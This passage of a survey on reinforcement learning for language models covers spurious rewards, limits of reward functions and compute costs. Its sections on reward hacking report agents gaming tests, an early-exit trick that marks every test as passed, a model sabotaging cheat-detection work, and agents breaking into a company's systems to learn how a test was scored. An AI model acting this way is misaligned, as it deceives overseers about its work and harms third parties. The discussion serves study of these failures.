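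*RL Grokking Recipe* also describes a stronger test, which used a family of artificial problems that required an unfamiliar strategy. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none of them, which suggests that its average success rate was below about one in 4,000 attempts. After reward training in stages on 742 other problems from the same family, the model solved all 100.

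This is hard to explain as a model becoming more reliable at something it could already do. It is still consistent with the arithmetic of GRPO. A reward for complete success alone would have been zero in almost every group at first, so the early stages had to give the model something easier to succeed at. Prakash and Buvanesh found the same with a path-finding puzzle, which their model learned only after practising on easier versions.

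*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to the dispute. When every attempt at a problem fails, a teacher provides a little guidance so that the model can succeed and learn from it. After training, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than it had before. Because the gain came from reward training and the teacher together, it doesn't show what reward alone would have done.

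*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reward training added new ability only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The model only becomes more reliable at problems that are too easy, and it gets no reward on problems that are too hard. Yue and colleagues mostly studied standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while the artificial problems in *RL Grokking Recipe* were designed to be unfamiliar.

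### Random and wrong rewards

The strongest evidence that reward training can bring out existing skills comes from rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used several different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

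| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one practice problem | 26.0 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, yet in one family of models they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, although correct rewards often helped them.

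Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning, in which the model writes out a solution as a Python program but can't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share to 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have brought the overall score to

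$$0.9 \times 60.9 + 0.1 \times 28.0 \approx 57.6\%$$

That is about 8 points, so the shift towards code explains less than half of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Even if every answer had used code, the shift would have added only 11.5 points. The model must also have become more accurate within each kind of answer, or changed in some other way.

The first version of the paper left open how random rewards could push a model in any particular direction. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits the proportion by which a training step can change a word piece's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word piece with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, an increase of only 11%, but can fall no further than 72%. A word piece with a probability of 2% is limited in both directions, at 1.6% and 2.4%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen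 whatever the model already does most of the time, which in Qwen's case included a habit associated with right answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, so training with poor rewards could bring out memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' results give this some support. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

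*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers that seem to switch the model to remembered answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Some of these changes could be ordinary improvements, so the evidence is weaker than the detailed account of the layers suggests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied the effect with practice problems that its researchers believe were not in Qwen's training data. In their account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. The effect may therefore not require leaked practice problems, although this doesn't rule out leaked test problems.

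The low starting score may also explain some of the gain. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training, by adding irrelevant text to the question. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who claims reward training has improved a model's reasoning should at least show that the training beats putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which takes little extra compute.

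These results are a good reason to distrust a gain measured on one Qwen model and one old test. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families of models and using random rewards as a control. Correct rewards still gave the largest gain on MATH-500 and mattered most on the newest problems, so the results don't show that correct rewards add nothing.

### Longer tasks with tools

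Most of this evidence comes from models that write one answer and stop. An agent that searches or runs programs can use the result of one action to choose the next, and this may change what reward training does.

Reward training could help here as pretraining did with the 20-press lock, by raising the chance of success at each step. An agent that opens the lock about once in a million attempts has about a 0.02% chance of opening it within 256 attempts, while one that opens it once in eight is almost certain to succeed. Small gains in reliability at each step of a long task can look like a new ability.

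Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for such an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. They varied both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each attempt. Some questions needed two independent searches, such as one for each of two things being compared. Others needed searches in a particular order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent first has to find out who the director is, and making more attempts with one search each can't replace the second search.

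The researchers trained one copy of the model with reward and another to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Test questions | Before training | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
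| Searches in order | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the last kind, the agent trained by reward solved five questions that the original model had not, and lost one. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training taught the agent new capabilities, but the numbers are too small to support this firmly. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would also fail 64 times in a row more often than not. With one attempt, the trained agent scored 33.5%, slightly below the original's 36.3%.

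The difference between reward and imitation is more convincing. The agent trained by reward solved nine ordered-search questions that the imitating agent missed, and missed only one that the imitating agent solved. Imitation also made the agent's searches much less varied. The imitating agent tried about 15 different series of searches per question, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the agent trained by reward. Copying a narrow set of expert solutions can evidently do harm when an agent has to adapt to what it finds.

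*KARL* (2026) reports larger gains from reward training on search tasks that can take up to 200 steps. After three rounds of training on one set of research questions, the agent's first attempt scored as well as the starting model's best of eight, and the better of its two attempts beat the starting model's best of 16. The trained agent did better at every number of attempts up to 16, which wouldn't happen if training had only made its first attempt more reliable. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so a limit of 16 may be too low to show the starting model overtaking the trained agent.

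The researchers also looked at practice questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training on other questions, a second agent solved 37.2% of these at least once in 16 attempts. This figure probably overstates the gain, because the starting model would also have solved some of these questions in another 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time.

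*KARL* shows more clearly what the agent learned. On 87 questions where every version found all the necessary documents, accuracy rose from 53% to 71% over two rounds of training, while the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32. Most of the searches it dropped were ones it had been making after it already had what it needed. It also got better at summarising its earlier work when its record grew too long. When the researchers used the trained model only to write summaries for the untrained one, the untrained model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Ordinary text rarely demonstrates when to stop searching or what to keep in a summary, so these skills are plausible examples of what reward adds to pretraining.

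Developers of tool-using agents still usually combine imitation with reward. NVIDIA recommends starting with examples, if the model needs them, and then using verifiable rewards. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow this order to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to recover from mistakes and faulty tools. They rewind a failed attempt to just before its first error, give the model a hint, and keep the new attempt if it succeeds. They then remove the hint and train the model to imitate the recovery, so it already knows some ways to recover when reward training begins.

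### Reward without human text

All of these experiments start from a model that has learned from human text, so they can show what reward adds to pretraining but not what reward could do without it. A language model with random weights would have almost no chance of earning a first reward in the usual way. If it chose each word piece at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular five-piece answer about once in $10^{25}$ attempts, whereas DeepSeek used about 5.3 million answers to train R1-Zero.

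Agents have learned without human examples where early success was easier to reach. AlphaZero did so through self-play and DreamerV3 with rewards for milestones, each learning one game at a time. To learn mathematics or office work this way, an agent would need tasks simple enough to solve by acting at random, followed by a series of harder ones that taught it to read the questions and led to problems people care about.

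## Can a reward say what people want?

However an agent learns, somebody has to decide what earns it a reward. This can go wrong in two ways. There may be no reward that expresses the goal, or there may be one but the designers write down a different one. Researchers have mostly studied the first problem with proofs and the second by observing agents that earn high rewards without achieving the goal.

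### Goals that fit no ordinary reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. This is a claim about goals, while *Reward is enough* makes a claim about abilities. A reward could express a goal perfectly and still be useless for training, like the reward for opening the silent lock.

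In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that the usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, can't express every goal. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. In an environment with two states and two actions, for example, it can't express the goal of taking a different action in each state.

Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its designer will accept left in the first room and right in the second, or the reverse, but not the same button in both. The designer assigns points to each button in each room so that both acceptable policies are optimal, with a total of 10 points each. Between them, these two policies press every button once. So do the two unacceptable policies, which must therefore also earn 20 points between them. Neither can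 earn more than 10, because 10 is the maximum, so each earns exactly 10 and is as optimal as the acceptable policies.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. Such a reward cannot express "always go in the same direction" on a grid, because if always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north from one square and east from the next. Nor can it make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is also optimal.

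Some of these failures are easy to repair. If the agent's state includes its last direction, the designer can subtract a point for every change of direction. A similar change fixes the two-room example. Rock, paper, scissors instead needs an opponent that learns. A player who always chooses rock will then start to lose, so an ordinary reward for winning is enough to discourage that strategy.

Abel and colleagues also estimated how often the problem arises by generating random sets of acceptable policies for tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets fitted no reward. A smaller share of sets fitted a reward when the policies in them differed more from one another. Real goals aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

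The share was higher under a looser standard, which lets acceptable policies earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. For example, if the agent has to press left at least once, a reward of 1 point for each left press gives the three acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 points and the unacceptable one 0. The rule about different buttons fails even this standard, because the two acceptable policies together always earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones.

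Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It requires an exact description of the environment and a list of acceptable behaviour. Someone who could list every acceptable policy for a household robot, in every kitchen it might enter, would already know how the robot should act and have little need for reinforcement learning. They also prove that even when a goal can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

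### Five conditions on a goal

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences meet five conditions.

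| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Serve both justice and happiness, without ever comparing them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Follow majority votes that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both sides doesn't change which is better | Make as many trips as possible while keeping average energy use under a limit |
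| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accept any risk to life, however small, for more money |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A given first step changes the strength of all later preferences by the same factor | Press a different button from last time |

The first four conditions come from the economic theory of rational choice. If a goal meets them, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth condition removes this dependence. If $t$ is the first step and $h$ is what follows, then

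$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, is a discount that can vary from step to step. Suppose one future is worth 10 points more than another. After a step with a discount of 0.9, it is worth 9 points more. A first step can weaken a preference or remove it, but never reverse it. In the two rooms, pressing left first makes right the better choice next, and pressing right first makes left better, so the goal breaks the condition.

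A dislike of risk can break it too. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 but varies. If it chooses the opposite of the first payment, its total is always 1. A designer who cares enough about steady results prefers the second policy, but the agent can follow it only by remembering the first payment. The designer can again fix this by including that payment in the state.

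Extra memory doesn't help with the other conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five, including the claim that any two experiences can be compared. They doubt that this is always appropriate, since it may make no sense to ask whether a walk on the beach is better than breakfast without saying in what respect. They don't propose abandoning reward, but they want researchers to also consider other ways of describing goals.

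An agent that has to choose between a fairer result and one that makes people happier will pick one, whether or not anybody can compare the two. The objection to a single reward is that it makes the designer decide in advance how to weigh fairness against happiness, perhaps without noticing.

When several people judge an agent's work, their majority preferences may not be transitive, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't match all three majorities.

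### Several rewards instead of one

Designers often want several things at once. A driverless taxi should be safe, fast and economical, and a single reward has to put these on one scale. Specialists in multi-objective reinforcement learning objected to *Reward is enough* on these grounds. They want agents to receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective.

Their mathematical argument is that a weighted sum, the simplest way to combine objectives, can miss the compromise a designer wants. Suppose a taxi has three possible daily plans, and its owner wants as many trips as possible while keeping average energy use within a limit. The designer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of energy above the limit and adds the same amount for each unit below it.

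| Plan | Trips | Energy use | Score at a price of 2 | Score at a price of 3 | Score at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | At the limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 1 unit over | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 unit under | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The owner wants plan A, but no energy penalty makes it the only best choice. Below 3 the taxi picks B and exceeds the limit, above 3 it picks C and leaves energy unused, and at exactly 3 all three plans score equally. The goal also breaks the independence condition. The owner prefers A to B, but prefers a coin toss between B and C, which averages 5 trips within the limit, to one between A and C, which averages 3.5.

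The critics also argue that vector rewards are more flexible. If fuel becomes expensive, an agent trained on one combined reward has to learn again with new weights. An agent that has learned about each objective separately may already have a policy that suits the new price. People could review what it did, adjust the balance between objectives and let it continue. It could also explain a bad decision by showing which objective it sacrificed and for which other one. The critics also cite animals, which have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, some of which must be met within seconds and others within days.

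Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also argued that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will cover special cases, whereas methods designed for several objectives may not work on other problems. The critics replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one number.

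*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) supports the critics' view of what each kind of reward can express. In the two rooms, for instance, one number could count left presses and another right presses, and the designer could require at least one of each. But a single reward could do the same if the designer gave it at the end, after looking at both counts. The taxi's owner could also give no reward for any day on which the taxi exceeds the limit, although this turns a limit on the average into a limit on each day. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to combine the objectives. Combining them only at the end lets a designer express more goals but makes the reward sparse, which makes learning harder.

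The argument for flexibility is stronger, because people do change their minds about trade-offs, but it doesn't refute *Reward is enough*. The critics accept that an agent with a single reward could in principle develop separate internal objectives, as animals did under natural selection. They also accept that their practical points don't count against a theoretical hypothesis.

### The boat that never finished

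Most rewards that have gone wrong in practice did not fail because of these limits. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

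DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The boat's case therefore closely resembles the circling bicycle's, except that nobody had added these points to help an agent learn. The game's makers had chosen them for people, who already know that the aim of a race is to finish it. A reward for finishing quickly would have expressed the goal well enough, but the designers used a different one.

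In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) makes a similar criticism of an example from *Reward is enough*, in which a kitchen robot learns many abilities by maximising cleanliness. The robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the dishes, the pets and the children. The designer can forbid this, but a new kind of pet or a new baby may require new rules, and a more capable robot needs more rules because it can do more. He adds that the robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

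### Better agents, worse results

Training raises the reward the designers wrote down, whether or not it matches what they meant. A more capable agent may understand their intent better, but it is also better at finding ways to raise that reward.

Experiments published in 2022 tested deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks, the length of their training, and how precisely they could observe and act. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal. In some cases, behaviour looked good up to a certain level of capability and then suddenly became much worse.

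In one of the traffic simulations, the real goal was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars from a ramp into the traffic. Larger ones learned to stop cars on the ramp so that they didn't slow the rest of the traffic. Suppose nine cars travel at 100 km/h while a tenth waits, for an average of 90. If letting the tenth car in slows all ten to 85, the reward is higher if that car stays on the ramp for good. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this problem.

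Learned rewards have the same weakness, because training also exploits a reward model's mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then used those smaller models to supply the reward.

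As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one. When the policy wrote many answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

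$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. To take invented values, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first formula gives a gold score that rises from 0 to 0.9 at $d = 3$ and is back at 0 by $d = 6$. Anyone watching only the small model's score would see steady improvement throughout.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. The divergence penalty that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. The researchers thought this result might depend on their settings. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people, who make mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit.

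### Cheating by language-model agents

By 2026, agents were cheating often enough that it was difficult to say how capable some of them were. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before an agent fails half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust, and the higher one is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. The gap also doesn't show how often the model cheated, because a few long tasks can change the estimate a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

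Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat can change a model in other ways. Its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used rewards to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to end the program early with a signal that caused the testing software to record every test as passed.

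The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in situations where cheating earned nothing. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, although nobody had trained it to. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so rewarding cheating strengthened the other behavior too.

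The researchers tested several remedies:

- Preventing the cheating also prevented the other bad behaviour, but this works only for cheats that developers can detect.
- Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. This could be worse than no remedy if developers test mainly with conversations.
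- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other bad behaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated as much as before. Presumably cheating with permission says less about what kind of character the model should have.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks where they worked. The last remedy is also strange to rely on, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward while the model still submits programs that don't work.

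### Remedies and their weak points

In its account of the boat, OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations, asking people for feedback, and learning the goal of a typical game from many games. It also warned that, with the last approach, an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty, and then apply this where the consequences are much more serious. Four other remedies have since attracted attention.

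Scoring each objective separately makes some failures easier to see. If the boat had received one score for targets and another for finishing, the second would have stayed at zero while the first climbed. But somebody still has to think of the right objectives. A taxi that scores well on speed, safety and energy may still drive through a flower bed if none of its scores penalizes that.

**Hidden checks.** A programming agent that can see its tests can write code that only returns the expected answers. Developers can keep some tests hidden, or look for signs of cheating after the agent has finished. How well this works depends on how hard the task is. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a cheat earns 1 point unless the check catches it. Honest work scores higher on average only if the check catches more than 70% of cheats. If each caught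 cheat also loses 1 point, catching more than 35% is enough. But on a task where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, the check has to catch more than 49% even with the penalty. Cheating therefore has the greatest advantage on the hardest problems, where people are also least able to recognise it.

A penalty also discourages only the cheats that the check catches, so training may favour better-hidden ones. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping another set of checks that never affects the reward and using it only to test whether the agent has learned to fool the others.

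A written scoring guide, or rubric, makes the reward easier to inspect and correct than a reward model's single score. But if the software just adds up the points, it has the same problem as the taxi's weighted sum. Suppose an essential safety warning earns 5 points and each of four optional items earns 2. An answer with all four optional items and no warning gets 8 points, while one with the warning and a single optional item gets 7. Giving zero to any answer without the warning fixes this, but it doesn't help when the guide leaves out a requirement or when an answer misleads the judging model into crediting content that isn't there.

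Silver and Sutton propose a system in which people state a goal in ordinary terms and a network turns it into a reward based on measurements. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The person would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination. A little human feedback could then guide a lot of learning, and mistakes in the initial reward could be corrected.

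*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an undated blog post, complains that Silver and Sutton don't explain how this would work, including which measurements should count, what happens when two conflict, and how the system can revise its reward without drifting from what the user wants. These are fair questions, though a short essay may not have had room to answer them.

A more basic difficulty is that a user's satisfaction is also only a proxy for what the user wants. A fitness assistant could raise satisfaction by giving good advice, but also by flattering the user or not mentioning a worrying heart rhythm. Some researchers expect developers to notice and penalise such behaviour, as they do other faults, because an agent that lies and cheats is a poor product. Others reply that developers can penalise only what they notice. An agent that never stops learning can change its behaviour after a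 complaint, but that is too late if it has already talked someone out of seeing a doctor.

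## Which is cheaper: more trials or more design?

Good rewards, practice environments and demonstrations all take skilled people's time. Trials mostly cost computing time, and on a physical robot they also cost repairs and supervision. Suppose a piece of design costs $D$ and cuts the number of attempts an agent needs from $N_0$ to $N_1$. If each attempt costs $c$, the design saves money when

$$D < (N_0 - N_1)\,c$$

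A better reward might cut the number of attempts an agent needs to learn a task from 10,000 to 1,000. On a real robot, where an attempt might cost $5, that saves $45,000. In a simulator, where an attempt might cost a tenth of a cent, it saves $9, which pays for a few minutes of an engineer's time.

### How little a pass or fail can teach

The number of attempts depends partly on how much an agent can learn from each one. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result gives on average at most

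$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This quantity, the binary entropy, is highest when success and failure are equally likely.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | About 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | About 12 |
| 1 in $2^{20}$ (the 20-press lock) | 0.00002 | About 49,000 |

Longer tasks make the problem worse, because each attempt takes more computation and is less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, so each result gives about 0.95 bits of information on average. It completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts, so each result gives about 0.0007 bits, which is about 1,400 times less.

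*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reward training with pretraining. Late in pretraining, a model can gain about 3 bits of information from each token, or word piece, that it learns to predict. In reward training, a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a result can gain at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less.

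This calculation counts only a pass-or-fail reward. A graded score can carry more than one bit. An agent also observes the results of its actions, and if it builds a model of its environment, as MuZero did, it can learn from those results even when it fails.

The calculation also doesn't account for what the information is about. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, from the checks on the 5.3 million answers used to train it, but that was enough to make it very good at competition mathematics.

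One explanation, from *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), is that most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any particular task, while the reward depends only on whether the model completed the task. Suppose a pretrained model already knows 1,000 approaches to a kind of problem, and only one works. Identifying it takes about 10 bits, far fewer than learning English from passes and fails would take.

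This would explain why reward training works quickly on strong pretrained models and slowly on agents that start from scratch. The essay calls the idea speculative and assumes that the reward is exactly what the designers want. It also treats each result as free of noise, but as Karpathy points out, rewarding a whole attempt also reinforces the mistakes in it.

### What more reward training buys

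Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how much language models improve as developers pay for more trials. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and regularly tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training. The success rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

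Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. In an invented example, $R_0$ is 20%, $A$ is 60%, $B$ is 2 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). The score is then 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000, 58% after 40,000 and 59% after 80,000.

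Khatri and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling also depended on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better early, such as training on small batches, fell behind with more compute. A larger model using a sixth of the reward-training compute overtook a smaller one, so a bigger pretrained model can replace many trials.

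The longest run accounted for 100,000 of the more than 400,000 GPU-hours in the study, and much of the rest went into comparing designs. Finding a good design can therefore take many trials. The ceilings may also be partly due to the supply of problems, because the models trained on the same set repeatedly.

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that further gains from reward training will be very expensive. His main evidence is a pair of graphs for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer questions, its AIME score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI gave it 100 times as much reward training, its score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reward training. A graph that includes o1's successor, o3, shows a similar rate.

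Early gains from reward training added little to total compute because developers started with so little of it. If reward training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that reward training would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain between successive GPT generations. In October 2025 he thought it could grow only another tenfold before further gains required much more total compute. In a November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a hundredfold increase.

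The small amount of information per attempt doesn't fully explain this slow rate. A fixed disadvantage would make every score require more compute, but it wouldn't reduce the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. A better explanation may be that answers get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts.

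The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had read his slopes from a few points on graphs with little detail. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though with far less compute than OpenAI used. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, 100 times as much reward training would bring the same gain as using 100 times as much compute to answer.

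Another advantage of reward training is that developers pay for it once, whereas they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI expects the cost of longer answers to shrink, since the price of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. The costs Ord describes therefore don't last as long, but developers still have to pay them to be first to reach a new level.

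Studies from 2026 support some prediction over limited ranges:

- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that fitted curves reliably predicted mathematics results at up to twice the compute, but did less well for coding and planning.
- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that gains are fastest in the middle of the curve, so a slope measured near either end can make reward training look worse than it is.
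- Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points to an agent's Elo rating. This allowed reliable predictions at up to 100 times the compute.

None of this tests Ord's millionfold estimate. The progress of leading models doesn't show whether the estimate is right either, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reward training.

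### The price of repeating evolution

Evolution is the extreme case of reward with almost no design. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, estimated how much computation it had involved. She multiplied about $10^{25}$ calculations a second, for all animals' nervous systems together, by about $10^{16}$ seconds since the first animals with neurons:

$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}$$

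That is about $10^{16}$ times the compute that Ord gives for pretraining a recent model. A million chips, each doing $10^{15}$ calculations a second, would need about three trillion years. Shulman and Bostrom had already argued in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match evolution's total.

Cotra treated her figure as an upper limit and expected the real requirement to be far lower. Evolution selects for whatever helps animals reproduce, including camouflage and resistance to disease, while a designer could select for learning ability directly. Simple games might also teach much of what a detailed natural world does. If direct selection, simpler worlds and shorter lives each reduced the requirement by a factor of 1,000, it would fall to $10^{32}$, which is still ten million times the pretraining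 figure. Direct selection is also hard to start, since Clune's bacteria would all score zero on an IQ test, leaving no differences to select on.

Cotra also made an estimate based on a single human life, using what Epoch AI describes as the computation a brain performs while it matures. Her median was about $10^{28}$ calculations, but she gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. The gap between the two estimates roughly measures how much computation developers might save by starting with the structure evolution produced.

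The evolutionary estimate could also be too low. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objects that the estimate includes compute for the animals' brains but not for the world they lived in. How much this would add depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. If the world took as much compute as the brains, the total would only double, but simulating the chemistry of every leaf would add far more.

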